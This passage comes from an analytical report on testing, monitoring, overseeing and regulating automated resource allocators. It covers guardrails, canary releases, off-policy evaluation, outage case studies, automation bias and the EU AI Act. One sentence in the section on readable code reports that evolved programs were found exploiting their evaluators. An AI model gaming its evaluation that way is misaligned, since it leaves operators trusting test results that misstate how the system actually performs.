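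Actions that each stay within the limits can add up to a problem. HELIOS could keep a tenth of its services down indefinitely without breaking a rule. *Key Considerations for Auto-Scaling* (2025) warns that containers, the packages in which Kubernetes runs programs, can overload a system together even when each stays within its own limit. In its experiments, one service took nearly five minutes to start under the default settings, and several copies starting together would each use a lot of processor time.

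The remedy is to limit the total number of moves. If HELIOS allowed each service only two moves a day, moves could cause at most 20 minutes of downtime per service each day, or 1.4%, instead of 10%. This limit need not prevent recovery from a disaster. When Ding and Wang simulated the loss of an Azure zone, HELIOS restarted the affected services elsewhere, and none of these restarts counted as a move. But the limit does not prevent swings or feedback within the permitted total, and two controllers that each obey their own limits can disturb each other.

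Each premise can fail, and each has a reasonable repair. But the repairs require knowledge of how things go wrong, which weakens the claim that nobody needs to understand the strategy. The argument seems to support a narrower conclusion, that an operator doesn't need to trust a strategy to avoid a harm that a tested, independent limit directly prevents. HELIOS's ban on premium services using spot machines comes close to this standard. For everything else, including waste and unfairness, the operator still needs evidence about the strategy itself.

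### What limits cost

A limit has almost no drawback while a healthy strategy stays well inside it. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) measured how often limits take effect when language models manage a load balancer. The models could take at most one server out of use at a time, make at most three changes per step, and change a server's share of traffic only by a limited amount. Proposals exceeded a limit in 0.56% of steps with three servers and 2.38% with nine. The rate was higher with nine partly because the models more often tried to remove several faulty servers at once. Removing them together may sometimes have been the right decision, so even a limit that rarely takes effect can slow a repair.

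The HELIOS ban on spot machines for premium services is expensive because spot machines are nearly always the cheapest option. All the rules together cost about $510 every three days. At the study's penalty rates, three days at 98% premium downtime would cost about $253,000. On those figures, the rules save money overall if such a crisis happens more than about once every four years.

But that assumes nobody intervenes for three days. If an alarm and an off switch let engineers stop the collapse within an hour, the damage would be about $3,500, and the rules would pay for themselves only if crises came every three weeks or so. These numbers are rough, since customers might leave after one bad hour. They still show that an operator with quick, reliable human intervention can set looser limits, and that one with nobody watching at night should accept a higher bill.

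Operators can also save money by choosing which limits to keep. In calm conditions the winning HELIOS program made no moves, so the limits on moving cost nothing, and nearly all of the $510 must come from the other rules. A test that removed one rule at a time would show how much protection each provides relative to its cost.

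## Testing and monitoring changes of strategy

Suppose an automatic search has written a new program for the web service. The program releases spare servers sooner after a surge and, in the search's own test, cuts the average reservation from 126 servers to 120. The operator can try it in stages, giving it a little more influence at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Faults it can reveal | Faults it misses |
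|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | The program runs on recorded traffic | Crashes, slow code, poor results on past demand | Users' reactions, and demand missing from the records |
| Shadow run | The program receives live data, but nobody carries out its orders | Missing data, late decisions, strange orders | The effects of those orders |
| Canary release | The program controls a small share of the service | Real failures and costs, if they are frequent | Rare events, and problems that need full scale |
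| Gradual extension | The share grows in steps | Problems of scale, regional differences | Conditions that don't occur during the extension |

At any point after the canary begins, the operator can roll back, which means restoring the old program.

### Replay and shadow runs

A replay takes few resources and can cover a year of traffic in an afternoon. But the recorded requests stay the same whatever the new program does, so a replay can't show how users would have reacted. It also tests only what engineers put into it. As Shen and colleagues point out, tests are evidence that a program meets its requirements only for the cases they cover.

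In a shadow run, the new program has to handle live data, including readings that arrive late or not at all. If it chooses the same order as the old program in 97% of cases, engineers can concentrate on the other 3%.

A shadow run can also make a sound allocator look broken. Suppose the new program orders 20 servers at 19:00. Nobody starts them, so at 19:01 the program still counts 100 running and orders 20 more. By 19:04 it has ordered 100 extra servers, although it might have stopped at 20 if the first ones had started. Engineers can give it a simulated count that includes its own orders, but they must then simulate the effects of those servers too.

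### Off-policy evaluation

Sometimes an operator can estimate a new strategy's results from decisions made under the old one. This is *off-policy evaluation*. The standard method weights each past result by how much more likely the new strategy is to take the recorded action than the old one was. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, state it as a formula, which for costs is

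estimated cost = (1/*N*) × sum of [*P*new(action) / *P*old(action)] × recorded cost,

where *N* is the number of records and both probabilities apply to the situation in which the old strategy acted.

Suppose the old strategy adds either 20 servers or 40 before each evening surge, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. The new strategy would add 20 with probability 0.4 and 40 with probability 0.6. The operator has records from ten evenings.

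| Action | Evenings | Average cost | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 20 | 8 | 50 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 8 × 50 × 0.5 = 200 |
| Add 40 | 2 | 30 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 2 × 30 × 3 = 180 |

The weighted totals add up to 380, so the new strategy should cost about 38 per evening. The old one cost 46.

The method gives unreliable estimates when the two strategies rarely agree. Suppose the old strategy added 40 servers with a probability of only 1%. There is then a 90% chance that it never did so in ten evenings. In that case, all ten records have a weight of about 0.4, and the estimate is 20. The new strategy looks nearly twice as good as it is because the sum includes no records of the action it would usually take. If the old strategy did add 40 servers on one of the evenings, that record gets a weight of 60 and the estimate jumps to about 198. Over many repetitions the estimates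 would average the correct 38, but the operator has only one set of ten evenings.

If the old strategy would never have added 40 servers, its records can't be used to estimate the result of doing so, however many there are. *Effective Evaluation using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (2017) calls the required condition *support*, which means that the old strategy must have had some chance of taking every action that the new one might take and that affects the result. An operator can ensure this by giving each action a small minimum probability. The same paper gives an example in which discarding one old strategy's records makes the estimate more precise, because a few very large weights can add more noise than the extra data removes.

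Most allocators always take the same action in the same situation, so engineers have to add some randomness to learn how other actions would perform. *Sayer* (Lécuyer, Kim and colleagues, 2021) examined a system in Microsoft's Azure cloud that decides how long to wait, from one to ten minutes, before rebooting a machine that has stopped responding. Waiting five minutes also shows what would have happened after three, but if the machine still hasn't responded, it doesn't show what would have happened after eight. Ordinary records therefore contain more evidence about short waits, and an estimate based on them misstated a new strategy's cost by 9%. More records of the same kind would not have corrected this error. To get complete evidence, Azure waited the full ten minutes in 35% of cases. Operators can similarly run extra capacity occasionally to reveal hidden demand.

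Random decisions can be expensive, so it matters where engineers use them. In a simulation with 10,000 possible actions, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 records concentrated on ten promising actions gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records spread evenly. This worked because the new strategy used only the ten best actions, and the promising ones were chosen using rough estimates of each action's results. If engineers know nothing about either the next strategy or the likely results, an even spread is the safest choice.

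The recorded probabilities also have to be right. *Ad-load Balancing via Off-policy Learning in a Content Marketplace* (2023) checks this by comparing how often each action occurred with how often it should have. If the recorded probability of adding 40 servers is 20%, but the allocator did it 300 times in 1,000, the weights are wrong.

The method's most serious limitation for allocators is that it treats decisions as independent. Lécuyer and colleagues warn that it may not suit decisions that change the load on a system and so affect later costs. For example, servers added at 19:00 are still running when the next decision is made at 19:05. The operator could treat an hour as one decision, but would then have to multiply the weights of the twelve five-minute decisions within it. If each has a weight of 3, the hour has a weight of 531,441. The method is therefore best suited to occasional,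 separate decisions, such as one reservation each evening.

### How long a canary has to run

Suppose 0.10% of requests normally fail, and the operator wants to know whether the new program raises this to 0.15%. The operator gives the program a small share of traffic and compares it with an equally large group that stays on the old one. Two conventions set the size of the test. A 5% significance level means that the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and 80% power means that it detects a real rise of this size 80% of the time. With failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of requests needed in each group is about

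*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve, for a 5% significance level and 80% power. For 0.10% and 0.15%, the result is about 78,000 requests in each group.

The web service receives 5,000 requests a second, so a 1% canary collects enough requests in 26 minutes. Using all the remaining traffic for comparison would cut this to about 16 minutes. A website with 10,000 requests a day would need more than two years at 1%, or 16 days if it split its traffic evenly. Smaller effects take much longer to detect, so detecting a rise to 0.125% requires about 282,000 requests in each group.

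These numbers hold only if requests fail independently. Under an allocator they usually don't, because one shortage causes thousands of failures at once. The new program differs from the old one mainly after a surge, so 78,000 requests on a quiet morning give almost no evidence about it. The operator should count surges instead. If the old program causes a shortage after 10% of surges and the new one after 20%, the same formula requires about 200 surges in each group. With one surge every evening and both programs running side by side, that takes six and a half months.

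Collecting enough yearly peaks to test a new program takes two centuries. A company with many services can combine their records, but if the services all peak on the same day, the records all reflect that day's peculiarities. The operator can simulate a peak, but a simulation has all the weaknesses of a replay. It might also be sensible to return to the old program before the yearly peak, because it has already handled at least a few.

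A small canary test can also make a new program look better than it is. If the program runs short of servers, it may borrow spare ones from the 99% of the service that the old program still controls. It will not have that reserve once it runs the whole service.

### Gradual extension and rollback

The share should grow slowly enough for problems to become visible between steps. The engineering blog ahmet.im discusses an outage at OpenAI in which a change passed its test on a staging cluster, a separate set of machines for trying out releases, and then reached all of the company's clusters within 29 minutes. Engineers received the first alerts after 22 minutes, when most of the rollout was over.

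Rolling out a change region by region won't reveal a fault if the condition that triggers it never occurs during the rollout. Google used this method for the quota feature behind its June 2025 outage. According to a passage of Google's report quoted by the software developer Willison, the faulty code ran only when it received a certain kind of policy change, and none came during the rollout. On 12 June an automated quota update with blank fields reached every region within seconds, and the quota system crashed worldwide. According to a preliminary report from Google (2025), engineers bypassed the quota check, and most regions recovered within two hours. One took longer because its policy database became overloaded. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as telling customers that it would have caught the fault in staging if it had put the new code behind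 a feature flag, a switch for enabling a feature in one region or project at a time.

Google had released the code gradually and the data all at once. An operator can easily do the same with a learned allocator, because newly fitted numbers look like data but can change its behaviour as much as new code. Cloudflare (2026), whose network carries traffic for many websites, reports that it now releases most internal configuration changes in steps and rolls them back automatically if health measurements worsen. In some of its systems, customers on the free plan get changes first. This limits commercial damage, but free customers bear more than their share of the risk and may not use the feature that breaks. A small random sample from every customer group would give better evidence of whether a change is safe.

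Rolling back a change is often quick. In February 2026, customers of Google's Gemini models had more errors than usual for about two hours. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) provisionally attributes the errors to a configuration change, and service returned to normal after engineers reversed it.

But restoring the old program, like using an off switch, doesn't bring back servers the new one has released. The records of the bad evening also remain. A scheduler that refits itself that night may treat the low capacity as low demand unless engineers mark or remove those records.

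### A clean-up task at Cloudflare

*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes an outage in which engineers stopped the fault fairly soon but then spent hours on repairs. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, which announces them to the internet so that traffic can reach them. Staff used to remove these addresses by hand when a customer asked. To reduce the risk of manual errors, engineers wrote a task to regularly find and delete addresses awaiting removal.

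The task requested a list of the addresses awaiting deletion but left one value in the request empty. The server ignored the empty value and returned every customer's addresses. The task treated them all as awaiting deletion and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, in the 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. The full repair took more than four hours after that because the task had also deleted some of the settings that connected addresses to services.

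Cloudflare had a staging environment with data much like its real data, but the mock data was not good enough to expose the fault. Its tests covered the steps a customer would take, but not a task that changes customers' data on its own, as the new task did. Among other changes, Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that stops withdrawals when they happen too fast or affect too many addresses.

### Whether readable code makes review easier

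Google DeepMind presents readability as an advantage of the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve wrote for Borg, but code review can miss a fault in readable code, as it did at Cloudflare. The faulty request was a single line that went into the company's code on 5 February and into service on 20 February. The line looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the server, in another part of the code, handles an empty value. Tuber and Trumic report that the initial review had concentrated on the process that customers use themselves.

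Evidence also favours readability, since researchers read the code of several evolved programs and found that they were exploiting their evaluators. But a short program isn't necessarily safe, since the 66-line program that Zhou and colleagues tested was slow.

Software can check readable code as well. Cloudflare has turned the lessons of its outages into written rules, and an AI reviewer flags code that appears to break them. One rule bans a command that crashes a program on an unexpected error. The company claims such rules would have prevented its two global outages in late 2025. That may be true, but its engineers wrote the rules after they knew what had gone wrong.

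All of this evidence comes from individual cases, and there seems to be no controlled study of whether reviewers find more faults in readable strategies than in opaque ones. An operator could run a small one by planting known faults and counting how many the reviewers catch. Judging by these cases, readable code lets a reviewer confirm a suspicion, but the reviewer still needs to know where to look. Readable code also doesn't reduce the number of reviews. A system like Autopoiesis could produce 144 programs in a day, and reading them at ten minutes each would take 24 hours.

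### How fast a strategy may change

The sample-size formula limits how often new versions can be released. If a test needs *n* requests and the canary receives *r* requests a second, each version has to stay in place for at least *n*/*r* seconds. For the web service with a 1% canary, this is the 26 minutes calculated above. If a new version arrives every ten minutes, each one handles only 30,000 requests, and the chance of detecting a rise from 0.10% to 0.15% falls from 80% to about 41%. The operator could increase the canary to 3% and complete the test in under nine minutes, but a bad version would then affect three times as many users at once.

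Frequent changes also give errors more chances to get through. If one in ten of 144 daily versions raises the failure rate to 0.15%, a test with 80% power will still miss about three of these harmful versions a day. Smaller increases are even harder to detect. Fifty versions that each add 0.01 percentage points would raise the failure rate from 0.10% to 0.60%, but detecting the first increase would take about 1.6 million requests in each group. Comparing each version only with the previous one could therefore miss the whole increase. An operator can guard against this by keeping one old version running on a small share of traffic and comparing new versions with it.

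So a strategy should not change faster than evidence about it accumulates. Some working systems seem to break this rule. For example, Microsoft's processor-speed agent and Meta's forecaster update too often for anyone to test each version on 78,000 requests.

Their engineers can test the updating procedure instead, because it stays the same. All of Meta's forecasts are evidence about one way of fitting a regression. The speed agent also gets evidence quickly, because it can measure within seconds whether a faster processor helped. The rule applies to whatever the operator has tested and relies on. A particular program has to stay fixed for long enough, while a procedure has to stay fixed and keep producing things that resemble those in the test. A refitted regression usually resembles earlier ones, but a newly written program may be unlike anything the procedure has produced before, so the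 procedure's record is a weaker guide to it.

Even a narrow and well-tried procedure can fail when its inputs change. Cloudflare (2025) describes an outage on 18 November 2025 that began with a file used by a machine-learning model to identify bots. Software rebuilt the file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network. After a change to database permissions, the file contained duplicate entries. It normally listed about 60 traits of web traffic, but the duplicates pushed it past the maximum of 200 and crashed the software that handles traffic. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so some files were good and others were bad. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Nearly three hours passed before they stopped producing new files and restored an old one.

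Cloudflare had good reason for the fast updates, because attackers change their methods quickly and waiting a day to test each file would have left customers exposed. But the fault in November was so obvious that a check of the file's size would have found it in a fraction of a second. Cloudflare reports that its systems now reject a file they can't read and keep using the previous one. A fast-changing system can run checks like these on every version, while engineers test its updating procedure for subtler faults over days or weeks.

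### What to watch in operation

Once the new program controls the whole service, the operator has to monitor both outcomes and strategy. *Outcome monitoring* measures results for users and the operator, such as failures, response times and idle servers. *Strategy monitoring* measures how the allocator reaches its decisions. Either can show a problem that the other misses. A broken forecaster may cause no failures in a quiet month, and even a perfect forecaster could not have obtained new servers during the AWS outage of October 2025.

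Outcomes can also worsen when nobody has changed the system. In *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), GitHub, which stores software code, describes two outages that were not caused by a code or configuration change. The number of commits, or saved changes to code, had risen from 1.4 billion a month in April to 2.9 billion, and GitHub hadn't expanded critical components in time. Tests of a new release would not have revealed this lack of capacity.

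**Results by user group.** An average can hide a serious failure. GitHub (2026) now measures failures in merging, reviewing and commenting on code separately, because a large volume of successful reads could mask a fault in writing. For the web service, suppose the 1% of requests from very large accounts start failing 5% of the time, while the rest still fail 0.10% of the time. The overall failure rate rises to only 0.149%, and the operator needs about 80,000 requests in each test group to detect the change. If the operator measures large accounts separately, it needs about 160 of their requests in each test group, which arrive among about 16,000 requests overall. The operator has to know which user group each user belongs to, just as researchers needed data on race to discover the disparity in the hospital software.

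**Forecast error and calibration.** A forecaster's average error can stay the same while its estimate of uncertainty becomes wrong. If the allocator reserves the 90% quantile, demand should exceed the reservation on about 10 evenings in 100. With a well-calibrated forecaster, 18 or more such evenings would occur only about 1% of the time, so 18 is a reason to investigate, while 12 is within normal variation. This check works even when the records don't show how large a peak was, because the operator needs to know only whether demand exceeded the reservation. It is of little use for a 99.9% quantile, because demand should exceed that on only about one evening in three years.

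**Drift in the inputs.** One common measure is the population stability index. For each category of input, it multiplies the change in that category's share by the logarithm of the ratio of new to old, and then adds up the results. Suppose long requests rise from 10% of traffic to 20%. The index is

(0.2 − 0.1) × ln(0.2/0.1) + (0.8 − 0.9) × ln(0.8/0.9) = 0.069 + 0.012 = 0.081.

The population stability index measures how far the mix of inputs has shifted from a baseline, and analysts commonly treat values below 0.1 as stable. Suppose long requests rise from 10% to 20% of all requests, and each takes ten times as much work as a short one. The index is only about 0.08, but the total work rises by 47% if the number of requests stays the same. Because the index doesn't weight categories by the work they cause, an operator should also track that work directly.

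Engineers can tell a change of strategy from a change in demand by saving a few hundred past situations and running each new version of the system on them. If Tuesday's version orders 158 servers in a situation where Monday's ordered 146, the strategy has changed.

Engineers can monitor what share of the system's orders exceed a guardrail's limit. If that share rises from 1% to 30%, the guardrail is determining much of the allocation. Outcome monitoring could miss this change because users may not notice any difference. A limit that never takes effect may be disconnected, and engineers can check this by sending it a forbidden order in a test.

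The latest release number may not be enough to identify what is running. Inngest runs background jobs for other companies' software. On 10 July 2026, a fault at a supplier left it unable to read the live values of its feature flags, so a release that day fell back to default settings, which changed how its services routed traffic (Inngest, 2026). The record of each decision should therefore include the code version, the fitted numbers, the settings and the limits that applied. In Cloudflare's November outage, matching errors to individual versions of the file would probably have shown much sooner that good and bad versions were alternating.

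Official guidance on this kind of testing and monitoring is at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held three workshops on monitoring AI systems in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report the results in six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. They found no trusted standards for methods or tools, and workshop participants were often unsure what to measure. The report concentrates on generative AI and lists problems without recommending tested solutions, so an operator of an allocator can use it as a checklist of problems but not as a monitoring procedure.

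Some participants were also unsure what to do after detecting an anomaly. An operator can decide much of this before a release. For example, the service might restore the old program automatically if the canary's failure rate is significantly higher than the comparison group's, while a report of 18 shortages in 100 evenings would go to an engineer who has time to look for the cause. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring, which is a good reason to automate rollbacks and reserve people's attention for investigations.

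## Human supervision, audit and law

If the web service fails a customer for an hour, the customer will want to know who is responsible, what went wrong and who can stop it from happening again. Accountability for an allocator therefore requires a named party who answers for the result, records that let somebody reconstruct the decision, and somebody with the power to change the system.

Human supervision, audit and law are each of little use without the others. If the logs record only how many servers were running, the manager who answers to the customer can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or a cap limited how many servers the system ordered. If a supplier owns the software, she may know exactly what went wrong but have no right to change it.

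Large organisations usually split the work of supervision. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a code under which companies that develop general-purpose AI models assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. An operator could borrow this scheme. The head of operations would own the risk that the allocator fails, another team would monitor it, an internal auditor would check both, and the board would oversee all of them. The code also requires companies to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without these resources, an auditor may be unable to rerun a decision and have to rely on the engineers' account of what happened.

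*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains two further conditions for real human control, *tracking* and *tracing*. Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons, and tracing means that its behaviour leads back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Tracing fails if an engineer switches on a program-writing allocator without knowing what sort of programs it writes, even if the engineer has formally accepted responsibility for it.

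### Approving, supervising and setting limits

Researchers distinguish three roles for the human overseer. A person *in the loop* approves each decision before it takes effect. A person *on the loop* watches the system and can intervene. A person *over the loop* sets objectives and limits, then reviews overall results.

| Typical pace of decisions | Suitable oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds to seconds | Set objectives and limits in advance | Choosing a processor's speed |
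| Hours | Supervise, with the power to intervene | Scheduling power stations for the evening peak |
| Months | Approve each decision | Changing the penalty for a missing server |

Many allocators make too many decisions for people to approve each one. If each check took ten seconds, checking every forecast that Meta's system makes would take 2,500 people working without a break. Human supervision is also too slow to help with the evening surge. If an alarm sounds at 19:01 and an engineer needs ten minutes to log in and work out what is happening, the reactive allocator will already have ended the shortage by itself.

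Whether people can supervise a system depends more on how long they have before harm becomes serious than on how quickly the system makes decisions. A faulty order for 400 servers takes a fraction of a second to place, but the waste builds up over hours, so a supervisor has time to cancel it. A wrong decision by an ambulance service can do harm within minutes, but the service makes few enough decisions for a dispatcher to look at each one.

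### The case against relying on intervention

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge set out the classic objection to human supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control. Engineers automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge gave several reasons to expect this to go badly.

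People are poor at watching a display on which almost nothing happens, and even motivated observers lose concentration within about half an hour. Supervisors' skills fade without practice, yet they have to take over when conditions are unusual and skill matters most. When a computer weighs more information than they can, and does so faster, they can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

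Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Suppose a programming error slowly increases the computing power needed for each request, and the allocator adds two servers a day to keep response times normal. If it starts with 100 servers and has a limit of 200, it can do this for 50 days. The engineers may see nothing wrong until the allocator reaches that limit, when the service needs twice its usual capacity. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of failure.

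*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system and discount evidence against it. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for both errors in a simple flight simulation with 80 students, some of whom had an automated aid. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. When it gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

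Later experiments suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the situation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Many approval screens create this difference in effort, because accepting takes one click and refusing requires a form.

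*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants made an identification, received advice and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These rates are far below the 65% in the flight simulation, probably in part because participants had committed to an answer before they received advice. A supervisor usually sees the allocator's proposal before making a judgment. The experiment also measured only how often people followed bad advice, and problems that nobody flags are probably a greater danger for someone supervising an allocator.

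Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. This matters for an allocator that is usually right. Suppose 10 orders in 1,000 are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 9 of those 10 but also 5% of the sound ones. She blocks 9 harmful orders and about 50 sound ones. Her review is worthwhile only if a harmful order does more than five and a half times as much harm as rejecting a sound one. If only one order in 10,000 is harmful, the ratio has to exceed about 550. So as an allocator improves, approving its decisions one by one becomes harder to justify, even if the reviewer remains just as accurate.

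### What people can still contribute

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Five of the nine recruited participants through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where working fast pays better than working carefully, and gave them tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Another three of the nine tested experts on tasks similar to their real work and found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

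Expertise doesn't fully protect reviewers from a system's errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer. In the American health-care programme that ranked patients by predicted cost, doctors corrected little of the disparity, probably because they saw one patient at a time. This is a reason to keep human reviewers and have them review totals across many cases.

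An operator can make review more effective by asking the reviewer for her own estimate before showing the allocator's, and by making it as easy to refuse an order as to accept it. It can also plant faulty orders among the real ones, much as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images. This keeps reviewers alert and measures how much they miss. If a reviewer catches only 12 of 40 planted faults, the operator should not count her approval as a safeguard.

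Bainbridge also wanted to keep people involved, and suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or at least practise on a simulator. The AWS outage of October 2025 shows why this practice is worthwhile, since engineers had to work out the recovery themselves, though they had hours to do it. People seem most useful for handling unfamiliar failures that last a while, and least useful for checking thousands of routine orders.

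### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on such systems. It entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. Most of these duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. The *deployer*, who uses it, has fewer. Some systems are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product such as a medical device. Others are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, and several of the listed uses involve allocation:

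- **Critical infrastructure (point 2):** safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.
- **Work (point 4):** allocating tasks to workers on the basis of individual behaviour or personal traits.
- **Public benefits (point 5a):** evaluating for a public authority whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including health care, or granting, reducing or withdrawing them.
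- **Emergencies (point 5d):** classifying emergency calls, dispatching first responders or setting their priority, and emergency patient triage.

As worded, point 4 covers a program that gives the worst shifts to nurses with low productivity scores, but probably not one that fills night shifts from a list of available nurses.

A listed use isn't always high-risk. According to Mondaq's *Article 6 de l’AI Act*, a provider can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions, such as performing only a narrow procedural task or doing preparatory work for a later assessment. The provider has to justify the claim in writing. Systems that profile individuals never qualify for the exemption.

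Four articles are directly relevant to self-optimising allocators. Article 12 requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its life, in enough detail to help identify risks and substantial changes. This supports the second part of accountability, although a log will not by itself show why a neural network chose 140 servers.

Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it in a safe state. They also have to "remain aware" of automation bias. This is a weak remedy, because the experiments suggest that effort and incentives matter, and a warning changes neither. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The measures have to suit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy, so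 a provider can rely on supervision or on limits set in advance.

Article 15(4) requires developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later decisions. This fits software that sends patrols wherever earlier patrols recorded crime. It might also fit an allocator that underestimates demand because its own shortages limited the use it recorded, if a regulator accepts that such a forecast is "biased".

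Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, including, where relevant, data on how it interacts with other AI systems. This analysis could reveal that two controllers, each stable on its own, become unstable when they run together, but only if someone obtains data from both.

### Systems that change after approval

A provider must assess a high-risk system against the EU AI Act's requirements before releasing it, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. The Act exempts changes that the provider planned from the start. Without this exemption, an allocator that refits itself every night could need a new assessment after each refit.

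Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

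Suppose a company sells ambulance-dispatch software that refits its travel-time estimates every night. The documentation states that no estimate may change by more than 10% in one night, and that the software keeps the old estimates if the new ones do worse on last month's calls. A refit within this plan needs no new assessment. If the software instead writes itself a new program for choosing ambulances, the company can describe in advance the test that each program has to pass, but not the programs themselves. It seems to be an open question whether describing the test is enough. The exception for changes described in advance is therefore easy to apply to re-estimation and harder to apply to learned rules, and it is doubtful whether it covers program rewriting.

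The provider carries out the assessment itself for the four kinds of use listed above. No outside body has to approve the list of planned changes, so a provider could write a very broad list and wait for an authority to object.

### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the regulation's publication date as 24 July 2026, and the regulation entered into force three days later. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the high-risk duties now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028.

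Systems already in service by then come under the duties only if their design later changes significantly. That test is awkward for a self-optimising allocator. One installed in November 2027 that refits itself every night may have a very different strategy by 2030, although nobody has redesigned it. If nightly refitting counts as part of the original design, the allocator could stay outside the rules for years. Mondaq adds that the timing is unclear for public authorities, which matters because they run many ambulance services.

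### Three allocators under the high-risk rules

| Allocator | High-risk? | What it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud autoscaler | Almost certainly not | It keeps a service running and has no safety function |
| Grid balancing system | Depends on its role | Whether it counts as a safety component |
| Ambulance dispatcher | Yes, if it is an AI system | Annex III names this use |

Many autoscalers don't meet the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, because people wrote all their rules. Some that use machine learning may also fall outside it. In guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission suggested that systems can fall outside the definition if they use machine learning to speed up established optimisation methods. It gave the example of a satellite network that predicts traffic and allocates bandwidth. The guidelines aren't binding, and an allocator that writes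 programs would be harder to exclude.

Even if an autoscaler is an AI system, it falls under point 2 only if it is a safety component. Cloud computing can be critical digital infrastructure, but the Act's preamble describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself, and that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. One example it gives is fire-alarm controls in cloud computing centres. An autoscaler doesn't fit this description, because the service needs it to function and it protects nobody directly. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity still requires larger cloud providers to manage risks to their services and report serious incidents, whatever kind of software is involved.

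An AI system that disconnects customers to prevent a blackout is a strong candidate for a "safety component" under the EU AI Act because it protects people and equipment. A program that times battery charging to maximise profit is not a strong candidate. The status of a system that matches generation to demand from minute to minute is less clear. Article 3(14), as adopted in 2024, includes components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and a failure of grid balancing could do that. But the preamble describes safety components as ones that infrastructure doesn't need in order to function, which would seem to exclude balancing because a grid can't function without it.

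The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in May 2026, and Mondaq's *EU Commission Opens Public Discusson On Draft Guidelines* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the areas they cover. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* (2026) reports that sixteen arbitration institutions objected in July that the draft could place duties on the wrong parties and make accountability less clear. A grid operator that buys its balancing software from one company and its forecasts from another could raise a similar objection.

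The wording of point 5d of the Act fits reactive allocation better than anticipatory allocation. It covers a system that chooses which ambulance to send, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only decides where idle ambulances should wait. The second system acts before a call comes in, so it hasn't dispatched anybody in the ordinary sense, and its provider might describe the work as preparatory. But if waiting in the wrong suburb adds six minutes to the journey, the choice of where to wait may matter more to the patient than the choice of vehicle.

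### Change plans for medical software

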